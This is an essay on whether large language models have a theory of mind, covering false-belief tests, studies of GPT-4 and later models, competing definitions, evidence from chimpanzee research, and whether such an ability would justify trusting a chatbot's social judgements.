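# Do large language models have a theory of mind, and does it matter for trusting their social judgements?

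## Theory of mind, its classic tests, and the first claims about language models

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions to oneself and others, and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. Psychologists have studied it since the late 1970s, first in chimpanzees and then mostly in young children. More recently, researchers have asked whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have it too.

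Suppose someone tells a chatbot that a close friend has gone quiet since a birthday dinner, pastes in the last few messages, and asks why. The chatbot might reply that the friend probably feels slighted by a remark at the table and is waiting for an apology. That reply is a social judgement, meaning any output that states or presupposes what a person believes, wants, knows, feels or will do. The user can't easily check it, because only the friend could confirm it and the friend isn't talking. Acting on it could repair the friendship or make things worse.

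Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* that saying a language model has a theory of mind implies that its judgements about mental states will stay reasonable and coherent even far outside its training data. We could then trust those judgements more across very different social situations. This argument may not justify trusting current models, either because they lack a theory of mind or because having one does not make their judgements as dependable as Muchovej and colleagues suppose.

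### From a chimpanzee to Sally and Anne

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether the chimpanzee has one. By their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They asked only whether the chimpanzee does this at all, not whether its theory is accurate or complete. They called it a theory because mental states can't be observed directly and because inferring them makes it possible to predict what others will do. Later writers have disputed what more the word "theory" should require.

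Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. They showed her short videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get bananas that were out of reach, for example hanging from the ceiling or lying beyond the bars. They paused each tape near its end and offered her two photographs, one showing a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on one problem, in which the man had to unload cement blocks from a box before he could move it.

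Sarah may have understood that the man wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. Premack and Woodruff saw that association might also explain her choices. She had reached and climbed for things all her life, and might have picked the photograph that completed a familiar sequence. They conceded that this experiment could not decide between the two explanations. They thought that expectations come from association in highly familiar situations, and that a theory is needed only in novel ones. The debate over language models has returned to much the same distinction.

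Developmental psychologists wanted a test that no one could pass by attending to the facts alone. When a person's beliefs are true, anyone who knows the facts can usually predict what that person will do without thinking about beliefs. Predictions based on the facts differ from predictions based on the person's beliefs only when the person is mistaken. In a false-belief task, therefore, a character is mistaken, and the right answer follows from the character's belief and not from the facts.

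The best-known version of the false-belief test is the unexpected-transfer task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983 with a story about a boy called Maxi and his chocolate. Most people now know it as the story of Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The correct answer to where Sally will look when she comes back is the basket. Leslie (2000) points out that reaching this answer requires taking into account both Sally's desire for the marble and her belief about where it is.

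In the unexpected-contents task, a misleading container causes the false belief. Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer devised the task for *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (1987). In a common form, a child opens a crayon box and finds candies inside. The experimenter then asks what Mary, who has never looked in the box, will think it contains.

Three-year-olds tend to get both tasks wrong systematically, expecting Maxi to look where the chocolate really is. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies and found that children move from below-chance to above-chance answers during the preschool years, across countries and many variations of the task. That result did a lot to make false belief the standard marker of theory of mind.

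The tasks also measure other things. Bloom and German (2000) note that a child who understands that beliefs can be false must still follow two characters through a story, work out what Sally could not have seen, and remember both where the object was and where it is now. Anything a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure is called an auxiliary demand. Auxiliary demands make failures harder to interpret, for models as much as for children.

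Sally's belief about the marble is a first-order belief, because it concerns the world. A second-order belief concerns somebody else's belief, as when Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket. Most children can follow stories about second-order beliefs at about six or seven. Higher orders add more layers, and Premack and Woodruff remarked that about four are enough to make people uncomfortable. People use the lower orders constantly in everyday social life. For example, "She thinks you're angry with her" is a second-order attribution, and quite a likely answer to the question about the silent friend.

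### How language models learn, and two problems for testing them

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers first tune these numbers to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Much of that text is about people, from novels to advice columns to quarrels in comment threads. The developers then fine-tune the model on instructions paired with good replies, and often on people's ratings of its answers. A reasoning model is trained further, largely on problems whose answers a program can check, to work through a problem in writing before it answers. None of these steps requires anyone to program in a rule about beliefs, so if a model can track beliefs, the ability came from training.

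Language models train on so much text that their training data may include test items or close copies of them, a problem called contamination that child psychologists never had. The Sally and Anne story appears in textbooks, lecture notes and thousands of papers, so a model can complete it correctly by recall. New stories reduce this risk but do not remove it, because they may differ from the old ones only in their names and props. Testers want material that is out of distribution, which means unlike the training material in a way that matters for the task. A story that only replaces the marble with a kitten does not qualify. The friend's silence is harder to classify. The training data will contain many fallings-out between friends, though not this one, and it is difficult to say in advance whether its details put it outside what the model has learned to handle.

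### Kosinski's forty tasks

Early results were poor. GPT-3 models scored at most 60% on a variation of the false-belief task on which people scored 90–100%, according to the survey of earlier work in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*. In February 2023, Michal Kosinski of Stanford University made the claim that drew wide attention. He revised the study twice that year after reviewers' comments.

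In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) proposed that theory of mind might emerge as a by-product of learning to predict language. Human writing is full of characters who believe different things, so a program would be better at continuing it if it kept track of who believes what. He tested this with 40 new tasks, 20 of each classic type. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the false-belief stories in August 2021, and the models' training data came from before September of that year.

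In one task, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn with a label that reads "chocolate". The model has to complete two sentences, one about what Sam sees when she opens the bag and one in which she phones a friend to say what she has found. The second sentence tests whether the model can predict Sam's belief. Kosinski paired this false-belief story with three controls in which small changes make her belief true.

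| Version of the story | What changes | What Sam should tell her friend |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Sam reads the label and does not look inside | Chocolate |
| Open container | Sam looks inside before she reads the label | Popcorn |
| Correct label | The label reads "popcorn" | Popcorn |
| Informed protagonist | A cousin tells Sam what is inside, and she believes it | Popcorn |

Each version also appears in reverse, with popcorn and chocolate swapped. That makes eight scenarios, each with two sentences for the model to complete. A model solved the task only if it got all sixteen completions right. Guessing between the two snacks would do this about once in 65,000 attempts. A crude rule such as "people say what is written on the label" would pass the false-belief story but fail when Sam has already looked inside.

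Kosinski tested eleven models. The smaller and older ones solved none of the tasks. GPT-3-davinci-003, from November 2022, and GPT-3.5-turbo, from March 2023, each solved 20%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% (90% of the unexpected-contents tasks and 60% of the unexpected-transfer tasks). Kosinski judged this equal to the performance of six-year-old children, based on averages from the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues. The comparison is loose, because his scoring was stricter than usual for studies of children.

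The effect of the controls may be more informative than the headline figures. GPT-3-davinci-003 solved 90% of the tasks in the first version of the study. Its score fell to 60% after Kosinski revised the stories and to 20% once the true-belief controls counted. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%. Much of the older model's success therefore seems to have come from something other than tracking beliefs, and a false-belief score without controls is weak evidence. GPT-4's success is harder to explain this way because its score dropped less.

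Kosinski considered recall, superficial language patterns and genuine tracking of mental states as explanations, and thought that the first two probably accounted for some of the correct answers. But he argued that a model which had memorised similar tasks would still need something like theory of mind to adapt the solutions to the controls and reversals. This seems too strong, because the controls rule out the simplest shortcuts but not a richer set of learned regularities about seeing, telling and labels that works only for stories of this type. The abstract of the journal version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), uses "ToM-like ability" where the preprint had "ToM". By then the psychologist Tomer Ullman had already made GPT-3-davinci-003 fail by altering two of the stories.

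### Higher orders of belief

Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), a group mostly at Google, went beyond first-order beliefs and compared models with adults instead of children. For *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, they wrote seven short stories by hand, each with three to five characters. Each story had twenty true-or-false statements, ten about mental states and ten of matching length about plain facts. They left the stories out of the paper to prevent contamination, a reasonable precaution given that OpenAI had found parts of another benchmark in GPT-4's training data. They tested five models and gathered 29,259 responses from people in the UK, each of whom judged one statement.

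Street and colleagues count the thinker's own mental state as the first order, so their orders 2 to 6 are what most psychologists call first to fifth order.

GPT-4's overall score did not differ significantly from that of the human sample. Flan-PaLM, a Google model, scored slightly below GPT-4. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance, and LaMDA, an older Google model, answered "true" to everything. At order 6, GPT-4 got 92.9% of the statements right and people got 82.1%, which is the basis for the abstract's claim that GPT-4 exceeded adult performance there. That difference was not statistically significant in the paper's own test, but the claim remains in the abstract of the journal version, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026). The significant difference was at order 5, where people got 98.2% right and GPT-4 got 82.1%.

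Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from these percentages. The test uses only fourteen different statements for each order, presented under four conditions. The human figures also count a statement as correct if more than half of the people who saw it answered correctly, so 98.2% does not mean that the typical adult was right 98.2% of the time. Street and colleagues concluded that the best models "have developed a generalised capacity for ToM", but did not assume that people and models reach their answers by the same process. Seven stories in a single format are weak evidence that the capacity is generalised.

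### Where the classic tests stand now

There is little doubt that recent language models can pass the classic tasks. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave first-order and second-order Sally and Anne stories to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. All scored perfectly except Grok-3-mini, which once merged what two characters knew in a second-order story. Claude also scored perfectly with its written reasoning switched off. Scores were nearly as high on stories about lies, jokes, sarcasm and bluffing.

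An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested for a subtler error, the "curse of knowledge", in which knowing where an object really is biases someone's prediction about a person who doesn't know. GPT-5 showed no sign of this error, assigning a probability of about 100% to the container that matched the character's belief at low, medium and high reasoning effort. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, assigned it between 43% and about 77%, depending on the condition. Developers have released stronger models since GPT-5, and there is little reason to expect them to do worse on these stories.

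The dispute is therefore now about what passing these tests shows. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) treat it as settled that models pass and ask how they do it. A model might have circuitry specialised for reasoning about other minds, it might have memorised the usual plots and their endings, or it might rely on general computations that it also uses for many other tasks.

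Recognition of the test certainly plays some part. De Haan and colleagues found phrases such as "this is a classic example of a false belief test" in the models' written reasoning. They doubt that recognition explains the improvement, since scores also rose on other kinds of task. Muchovej and colleagues object more fundamentally to relying on the classic tests, because psychologists designed them to exclude the shortcuts that a child might use. The psychologists had no reason to make the stories unlike published ones, since four-year-olds, unlike language models, have not been exposed to forty years of papers about the Sally-Anne test.

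## What it means to have a theory of mind

People who agree that GPT-5 passes the Sally-Anne test can still disagree about whether it has a theory of mind, because they mean different things by "have". Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think this ambiguity explains much of the conflict between published findings. They separate three claims that researchers make in the same words:

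- The model gives the answers that people give when they attribute mental states (behaviour matching).
- The model also reaches those answers by the computations that people use, whatever those are (computation matching).
- Those shared computations are also theory-like. They consist of a model of how mental states cause actions, which the reasoner can run in reverse to find the mental states behind an action.

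Each claim includes the one above it, so showing that a model gives the answers people give doesn't establish the other two. A chatbot that attributes the friend's silence to a remark at the birthday dinner may well be giving the answer most people would give. It could have reached that same answer either by combining what the friend heard with what the friend probably hoped for from the evening, or by picking up from many advice columns that silence after a party usually means hurt feelings.

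Hu and colleagues illustrate the gap with the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and holds up a mirror. A child who reaches for her own forehead, and not for the reflection, seems to recognise herself. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot appears in its field of view would also pass, but this would not show that it recognises itself. Nor would it make the test worthless for children. They are not programmed with that rule, so the same behaviour can be good evidence that they recognise themselves.

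Their other analogy is a program that multiplies by looking up stored products. Whenever it fails on a pair of numbers, someone adds the right answer to the table, so its score rises but its method doesn't change. Anyone who only wants correct products may not mind, and people use memorised tables too. But the program can't multiply a pair that nobody has entered, whereas a child who has learned long multiplication can.

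Hu and colleagues think that most studies that find a theory of mind in language models compare the models' answers with people's, while most that find none look for signs of a different computation, so both may be right. They want future tests to examine computations, partly because nobody could list all the behaviour that a theory of mind makes possible. They admit that it is unclear what would make two computations the same when psychologists describe one in symbols and the other consists of activity spread across a network. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial theory of mind in large language models*, accept that current models perform much as people do but argue that the internal processes are essentially different, so their term "artificial theory of mind" in effect means behaviour matching without computation matching.

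### A causal model that runs in both directions

Muchovej and colleagues base their argument on the theory-like view. They call a theory of mind a theory because one unified set of principles both predicts and explains behaviour. These principles form a causal model of how mental states produce actions, and the part that predicts an action from mental states and circumstances is the forward model. They do not require the principles to be the ones people use, so a language model could have a theory of mind in their sense without computation matching. The three nested claims leave out this possibility.

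In people, the usual candidate for the central principle is rational planning. Observers expect others to pursue what they want, given what they believe, without needless effort. The naive utility calculus, which Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues set out in 2016, expresses this idea in quantities ("naive" refers to the everyday psychology of people untrained in the subject). In this theory, observers assume that a person tends to choose the action with the greatest utility, which is its reward minus its cost.

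Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, give the example of Ali, who picks a bar after work. Ali likes good bars and dislikes walking, so a bar's utility is its quality minus its distance. The chance that he picks a bar is proportional to the exponential of its utility, exp(quality − distance). A good bar nearby is the most likely choice, but a poor one far away remains possible because the exponential is positive even when the utility is negative.

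The same rule applies to a colleague choosing between a café next door and one several streets away. Suppose she values her favourite café 1.8 units more than the other, and the longer walk subtracts 0.4 units. If the far café is her favourite, going there is worth 1.4 units more than going next door. The odds that she goes there are exp(1.4) to 1, or about 4 to 1, so the forward model predicts the longer walk with a probability of 0.8. If the near café is her favourite, going to the far one is worth 2.2 units less, and the probability is about 0.1.

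Now suppose someone sees her walk past the near café to the far one and wonders which she prefers. Mental-state inference, the step from an observed action back to the beliefs or desires behind it, runs the forward model in reverse by Bayes' rule:

P(mental state | action) ∝ P(action | mental state) × P(mental state)

The last term is the prior, meaning how probable the observer thought the mental state was before seeing the action. An observer who knows nothing about her tastes starts with a probability of 0.5 for each café.

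| Her favourite | Prior | Chance of this walk | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far café | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Near café | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The products add up to 0.45, and dividing each by that sum gives the posterior, the observer's new probability.

The observer can account for her beliefs in the same way. Suppose that, whichever café she prefers, the observer gives a probability of 0.2 that she thinks the near one is closed today, in which case she would certainly go to the far one. Her walk to the far café is then weaker evidence about her tastes. The probability that she makes it is 0.84 if she prefers the far café and 0.28 if she prefers the near one, so the posterior probability that she prefers the far café falls from 0.89 to 0.75. The probability that she thinks the near café is closed rises from 0.2 to about 0.36. The calculation doesn't depend on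 whether the café is really closed, so a model of this sort needs no special rule for false beliefs.

A theory of mind has to supply a suitable model for each new situation, with any number of people and any depth of beliefs about beliefs. The calculation about one colleague and two cafés is only one such model. Chandra and colleagues compare these models to circuit diagrams, each of which applies the theory of electromagnetism to one device without being that theory. Critics of "theory-theory", the view that people's understanding of minds is a theory, have long doubted that one finite body of knowledge could supply a model for every situation. They also ask how a theory confined to minds could guide judgements that depend on everything else a person knows, for instance that people can't walk through walls.

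Chandra and colleagues use a small programming language called memo to describe what a theory of mind contains. Its basic terms, such as "thinks", "wants" and "chooses", combine into models of particular situations, while facts about things such as bars and walls come from outside the language. In one of their examples, Zoe wants to meet Ali but does not know which bar he has chosen. WebPPL, a more general language for reasoning about probabilities, accepts a program in which Zoe's choice depends on where Ali actually is, and the program wrongly predicts that they are almost certain to meet. Memo rejects the equivalent program because Zoe has no way of knowing where Ali is. On this account, a theory of mind consists largely of restrictions like this one. A language model with such a theory would not have characters act on information they had no way of getting, whatever the story was about.

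### Simulation and visible cues

People may attribute mental states, at least some of the time, by using their own decision-making as a stand-in for somebody else's rather than by applying a theory. This view is called simulation theory. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, describes the observer as asking how they would behave in the other person's position, with that person's beliefs and desires. To predict the colleague's walk, an observer imagines preferring the far café's coffee and considers whether the walk seems worth it, without needing a principle about rewards and costs. The method works to the extent that the two people make choices in the same way.

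It is hard to say what simulating another person's mind would mean for a language model, which has no body or physical needs. Training on human writing teaches it to continue a text as the writer might have, which looks a little like taking the writer's perspective. But it is unclear whether this counts as using the model's own decision process to understand the writer, as simulation requires, because nobody knows how closely that process resembles a person's.

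A system might instead map visible cues directly to mental states. Someone who sees a scowl may register anger without considering what an angry person is likely to do. For a language model the cues would be words, and "birthday dinner", "a remark" and "hasn't written since" might lead straight to "feels slighted". Such a mapping can be very large and very accurate, and nobody could tell its answers from those of a causal model on cases within the range that shaped it.

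Cuzzolin argues that people combine simulation with theory. When simulation is not enough to work out what someone is thinking, they form hypotheses and look for evidence. For example, someone whose friend is tapping nervously on the table might ask careful questions to find out whether the friend is bored or worried. If this is right, a language model that matched people's computations would use a theory only some of the time. Hu and colleagues take no position on which account of human computation is correct, so their case for testing computations does not depend on theory-theory.

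### Partial theories and unfamiliar ones

A theory of mind can also be incomplete. Chandra and colleagues want a framework that can express both an adult's theory and that of a three-year-old who cannot represent false beliefs, so that researchers can state exactly what the child gains later. They describe a model by Noah Goodman and colleagues (2006) in which the child gains a single variable. The model begins with a network of four variables, in which an agent pursues its goals according to the true state of the world. After observing the agent's behaviour, the model learns a five-variable network in which the agent acts on a belief that depends on what the agent has perceived. An observer with only the smaller network still has a forward model, which works well as long as the agent is not mistaken about the world.

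A theory of mind can also be incomplete because it covers only some kinds of situation. Muchovej and colleagues consider the possibility that a language model builds narrow causal models within certain domains, each sensible on its own but inconsistent with the others. If so, users would learn more from knowing which mental states a language model can represent, and in what kinds of situation, than from a yes-or-no verdict.

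A model's theory of mind (ToM) does not have to resemble the human one. Muchovej and colleagues write that "there is not one ToM", since the causal models differ between children and adults, between humans and other primates, and to some extent across cultures. Benchmarks that score answers against adult judgements could therefore miss a theory that takes another form. According to Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, van der Meulen and colleagues similarly think that a system that perceives and processes the world differently from people will probably also express theory of mind differently.

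If a model can have a theory of mind even when neither its answers nor its computations match people's, we need some other way to tell an unfamiliar theory from no theory at all. Muchovej and colleagues propose that any theory of mind must at least be coherent, abstract and consistent.

Cuzzolin's formal definition illustrates the problem. It describes machine theory of mind as learning a mapping from agents, or classes of agents, to models. Each model maps an environment to "insights" about the agent, such as an intention, a likely next decision or an emotional state. In the colleague example, the learning process would turn what the observer knows about her into a model, which would take a street with two cafés as input and return a prediction. But a lookup table is also a mapping, so a system with a stored answer for every person and every street would satisfy the definition as written.

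Cuzzolin uses eight principles to narrow down what counts as a machine theory of mind. Among other things, the machine should keep learning from experience, start from a simulation of itself when it has no evidence about someone, seek new evidence when it is unsure, and handle beliefs about beliefs. Several of these seem more like qualities of a good observer of people than conditions for having a theory of mind. Requiring continual learning would also exclude a language model whose parameters stay fixed after training, unless the surrounding software gave it another way to learn.

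### Pang and colleagues on simpler explanations

If a theory of mind can be partial and unlike ours, it is easier to attribute one to a system that has none. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to the journal that published Kosinski's study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to rule out simpler explanations first. They take this advice from animal research, where scientists who follow Morgan's Canon explain behaviour by "lower" mental faculties wherever possible. They concede that the canon may lack justification, but think it is also a mistake to overlook association as an explanation.

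*Doing Things with Words* (2025) applies much the same rule to test design, using two criteria from Quesque and Rossetti. The first is that lower-level processes should not be able to explain success. The second, "non-merging", is that the test must require the test-taker to keep a character's knowledge separate from its own. This second criterion is awkward to apply to language models because they usually receive the entire conversation, including the parts that a character missed.

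Pang and colleagues acknowledge that Kosinski used controls to exclude simple heuristics, but they want researchers to examine associative learning and explicit training as well. Because scores jumped so suddenly, they think developers probably trained or engineered the newer models to solve theory-of-mind tasks. Such training should be detectable, because a model would infer a false belief wherever a story followed the familiar pattern, even if the container was transparent and the character could see what was in it.

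Pang and colleagues add that both the training text and the human ratings used in fine-tuning come from people who have a theory of mind. A model might therefore pass theory-of-mind tests by recognising patterns those people left behind. To check this, testers would need tasks with "radically different patterns" from the published ones. They conclude that success on isolated tasks is insufficient evidence that a language model has a theory of mind, and that a convincing case would need several kinds of evidence that agree. They do not conclude that language models lack a theory of mind.

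Kosinski does not appear to have published a reply, but his by-product hypothesis addresses part of the objection. If the hypothesis is right, a model would acquire a theory of mind by learning from text written by people who have one, so learning that way can hardly be a reason to deny that the model has one.

The point about explicit training seems weaker than the call for better tests. A sudden jump in scores could come from explicit training or from a general improvement in following stories, and Pang and colleagues offer no direct evidence of what developers did. Explicit training also would not settle what kind of ability a model has, since a child who learns long multiplication by drill has still learned to multiply. A model might fail the transparent-container test because it does not grasp what transparency implies, so failure is not clear evidence of explicit training. Hu and colleagues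 would hesitate to count that kind of failure as a lack of theory of mind.

### Which definitions extend to new situations

Matching human behaviour on a theory-of-mind test gives little reason to expect good judgements in unfamiliar situations, since a large enough lookup table would score just as well. A high score shows that a model answers as people do on the test items and, if the testers sampled them fairly, on similar items.

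With computation matching, a model would use the same computations as people, so it would treat a new situation as they would, mistakes included. How well this works across new situations depends on what the computations are. Direct links from cues to feelings would fail where the meaning of the cues had changed. Simulation would work in any situation the simulator could imagine being in, as long as the other person made choices in a similar way.

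A theory-like model gives the most direct reason to trust an observer's social judgements. Suppose the observer has concluded, with a probability of 0.89, that the colleague prefers the far café, and the next day it pours. The observer has never seen her choose in the rain. If the observer raises the penalty for the longer walk from 0.4 to 2.4 units and changes nothing else, the forward model gives a probability of about 0.32 that she will go to the far café, compared with 0.72 on another dry day. This prediction relies on a principle about how penalties affect what people choose, which the observer could have learned from quite different choices.

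Hu and colleagues recommend testing whether a model can apply a principle it has learned to a different kind of scene. In AGENT, a benchmark that Shu and colleagues introduced in 2021, a model may learn from scenes in which a figure saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking round a pit. It is then tested on scenes in which the figure can save effort by going through a hole in a barrier.

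The claim by Muchovej and colleagues that having a theory of mind implies reasonable judgements far outside the training data therefore depends on the theory-like definition. It also requires knowledge beyond the theory, though it doesn't require the model to compute as people do. The rain prediction works only if the observer knows that people mind getting wet, which is not a fact about beliefs and desires in general. Cuzzolin, who also expects theory of mind to help with rare situations, calls it an open question how an ability built on observation can make up for missing observations. A wrong theory also extends to new cases as readily as a right one. The four-variable network applies to any story, but it predicts wrongly whenever a character's mistaken belief affects what they do.

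## Why having a theory of mind would justify trust, and where the argument can fail

Muchovej and colleagues make their case for trust in a few lines near the end of their paper. It has four steps:

1. A system with a theory of mind has one causal model of how mental states produce behaviour.
2. Such a model applies to situations unlike the ones it was learned from.
3. The system's judgements about minds therefore stay reasonable and coherent in new situations.
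4. We may therefore have more confidence in those judgements, even when the situations vary widely.

The argument starts by defining "theory of mind", and it will not persuade anyone who uses the term to mean only behaviour matching. If two systems do equally well on familiar questions and only one has a theory of mind, the argument gives us a reason to prefer that one on unfamiliar questions, but we can't infer from it how often that system will be right.

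Muchovej and colleagues put "reasonableness" in quotation marks and do not define it. They allow that a theory of mind may be consistent while its predictions are wrong, so the word can't mean correctness. But the person with the silent friend wants a correct answer, or at least a fair estimate of the odds.

### Why one model would cover new cases

In the 1990s, the primatologist Andrew Whiten gave a reason to think that inferring a mental state between causes and behaviour helps an observer with new cases. He was asking when an animal that reads behaviour well becomes a reader of minds, and he borrowed an example from Neal Miller's work on thirst in rats. An experimenter can make a rat drink by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt solution. The rat then presses a bar faster for water, drinks more, and tolerates more bitter quinine in what it drinks. An observer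 needs nine links to connect each cause directly to each effect, but only six if every cause produces thirst and thirst produces every effect. Thirst is then an intervening variable, a single state that links many causes to many effects.

An observer could also treat "she knows where the food is" as an intervening variable. She may have hidden the food herself, watched someone else hide it, or heard about it from a friend. Knowing where it is, she may walk straight to it, lead others away from it, or stop searching elsewhere. With ten such cues and ten such behaviours, an observer needs 100 rules to link each cue directly to each behaviour, but only 20 to link the cues to knowledge and knowledge to the behaviours.

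The 20 links also cover cues and behaviours that the observer has never seen together. Suppose the observer learns that reading a note, an eleventh cue, can tell someone where the food is. One new link connects the note to all ten behaviours, whereas the observer with separate rules has to learn ten more rules. The trust argument depends on this kind of generalisation, which makes the step from a causal model to new cases plausible.

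The 20 links cover new combinations of familiar cues and behaviours, but the observer still has to learn what an unfamiliar cue means. If the silent friend comes from a family in which people show respect by waiting to be approached, a model that hasn't learned this custom will misread her silence, however well the rest of its theory works. One wrong link from a cue to knowledge can also cause ten wrong predictions, whereas one wrong rule out of the 100 causes only one. A system with a theory of mind should therefore make fewer kinds of mistake than one without, but repeat those mistakes across many situations.

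### Reading minds or reading behaviour

Whiten's question about animals became a long dispute over apes. In 1996, Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy reported that young chimpanzees begged for food from a person with a bucket over her head about as readily as from one who could see them. Four years later, Brian Hare and colleagues got a different result by making chimpanzees compete. A low-ranking animal and a dominant one faced two pieces of food, one of which only the low-ranking animal could see. The low-ranking animal tended to go for that piece, as if it knew its rival could not see it.

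Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk replied that a rule about behaviour would produce the same choice. The low-ranking chimpanzee might have learned that a dominant animal usually takes food it has been facing, without understanding that the other animal sees anything. They thought the problem affected nearly all experiments of this type. An animal that reads minds has to infer what another animal sees from something observable, such as where its head is pointing, and an animal that reads only behaviour can always make the same prediction directly from that observation.

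Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist who reviewed the evidence on primates in 1998 and found none of it convincing, proposed an experiment to get round this. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles, one see-through and one opaque, that differ on the outside only in the colour of their rims. It can then beg from either of two people, each wearing one of the pairs. The chimpanzee has never watched anyone behave in either pair, so it has no rule about behaviour to apply, but it knows from its own experience which pair lets the wearer see. If it begs from the person in the see-through pair, it has apparently attributed sight to her. In Whiten's terms, rim colour is a new cue, and the experiment tests whether one link from that cue to "can see" changes what the chimpanzee expects people to do.

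Researchers have since run versions of the test. Katja Karg and colleagues reported in 2015 that chimpanzees used their own experience of see-through and opaque objects when competing with a person, but not when following a person's gaze. In 2019, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues let apes learn that a barrier was either see-through or opaque at close range, then showed them films of an actor behind it. Only apes with experience of the opaque barrier looked to where the actor would mistakenly expect an object to be. The philosopher Robert Lurz had already argued that even passing the goggles test would not prove that a chimpanzee reasons about seeing. It might learn that one pair of goggles blocks a line of gaze, which is a fact about bodies and objects, and reason about that instead.

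Muchovej and colleagues remark that this debate has concentrated on which mental states primates can represent and has neglected whether their abilities are coherent, abstract and consistent. That criticism seems right when the question is trust. If "has a line of gaze to the food" connects as many cues to as many behaviours as "sees the food" does, an observer who uses it will predict just as well in new cases. The argument for trust depends on having an intervening variable that links cues to behaviours in the right way, and it matters less whether that variable is really a mental one. So a system could earn the same confidence without having a theory of mind in the strict sense.

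### From a sound theory to a sound judgement

The last two steps of the argument go from having a model that applies to new cases to making judgements that deserve more confidence, and they can fail in several ways.

The argument can fail if the system's theory of mind is wrong. The definition used by Muchovej and colleagues includes theories unlike an adult's. For example, a three-year-old who expects Maxi to look where the chocolate really is may be applying a coherent but mistaken theory. A language model could meet the definition with a theory as limited as that, or with one that differs from ours in ways nobody has mapped. The more kinds of theory the definition includes, the less we can infer about a system's judgements from the fact that it has one.

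A system with a correct theory may also lack facts. The chatbot has only the user's account of the dinner and a few pasted messages. If the friend has been in hospital since Tuesday, the chatbot can't work that out from a theory of mind. A good theory can at least keep the system from being too sure. In the example of the two cafés, considering that the colleague might have thought the near one was closed made the observer less sure of her tastes. A system that never considers such possibilities will be overconfident even if it reasons correctly from the facts it has.

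A system can also have a correct theory and the relevant facts and still fail to use them properly, as people often do. In a 2007 experiment by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom, a girl puts her violin in a blue container and goes out to play. Her sister moves it to another container and rearranges all four containers in the room. Adults then estimated the probability that the girl would look first in each one. The right answer depends only on her belief that the violin is in the blue container, but people who knew where the violin was let that knowledge affect their answers, a bias called the curse of knowledge.

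In *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Nutchanon Yongsatianchot reports rerunning this experiment with GPT-5 and other models. By his account of the original results, knowing the violin's true location raised the probability people gave to that container by 11 percentage points. Plausibility had a further 15-point effect when the violin's new container stood where the blue one had been, so that the girl might sensibly look there. GPT-5 showed neither effect.

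The adults in this experiment certainly have a theory of mind, but they did worse than a system whose theory of mind is disputed. Having a theory of mind evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement, and we can't conclude that a system has one because it judges well on a single task.

Yongsatianchot also asked the models to predict how the average person would answer. GPT-5 predicted that people would give the blue container 80–85%, but the human averages were between 59% and 71%. Depending on reasoning effort, between 46% and 62% of its written reasoning mentioned research findings, such as that 80–90% of people choose the original container. Those findings usually come from simpler versions of the task with two containers. GPT-5 correctly identified what someone with the girl's belief ought to do but overestimated how well people work this out. A chatbot with the same tendency might predict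 that the silent friend drew the sensible conclusion from an apology when she had misread it.

GPT-5's perfect score does not show that newer models avoid the curse of knowledge in other settings. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models speak as characters in games. In one scene, the model plays a character who doesn't speak Spanish and overhears two mechanics discussing in Spanish where someone has hidden a mirror. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics were discussing. The model understands Spanish, and its reply reveals both the mirror and its hiding place, a warehouse. Each scene had a second version with a different hidden fact, so that Zhang could subtract lucky guesses.

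When speech was in a language the character did not know, eleven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, used it 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. When the character could not hear the speech, the figure was 72 points. Yet when asked separately whether the character understood the foreign speech, ten of the eleven models answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. Models used the foreign speech about as often in the scenes where they had answered correctly.

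The strongest commercial models did much better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol stayed at or below 1 point in every main condition, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at or below 5.4. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points on the foreign-language scenes at low reasoning effort, but 3 at high effort. When Zhang combined changes to the scene's format, none of which altered what the character could hear, Sonnet 5.5 rose from 0.5 to 13 points and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21.

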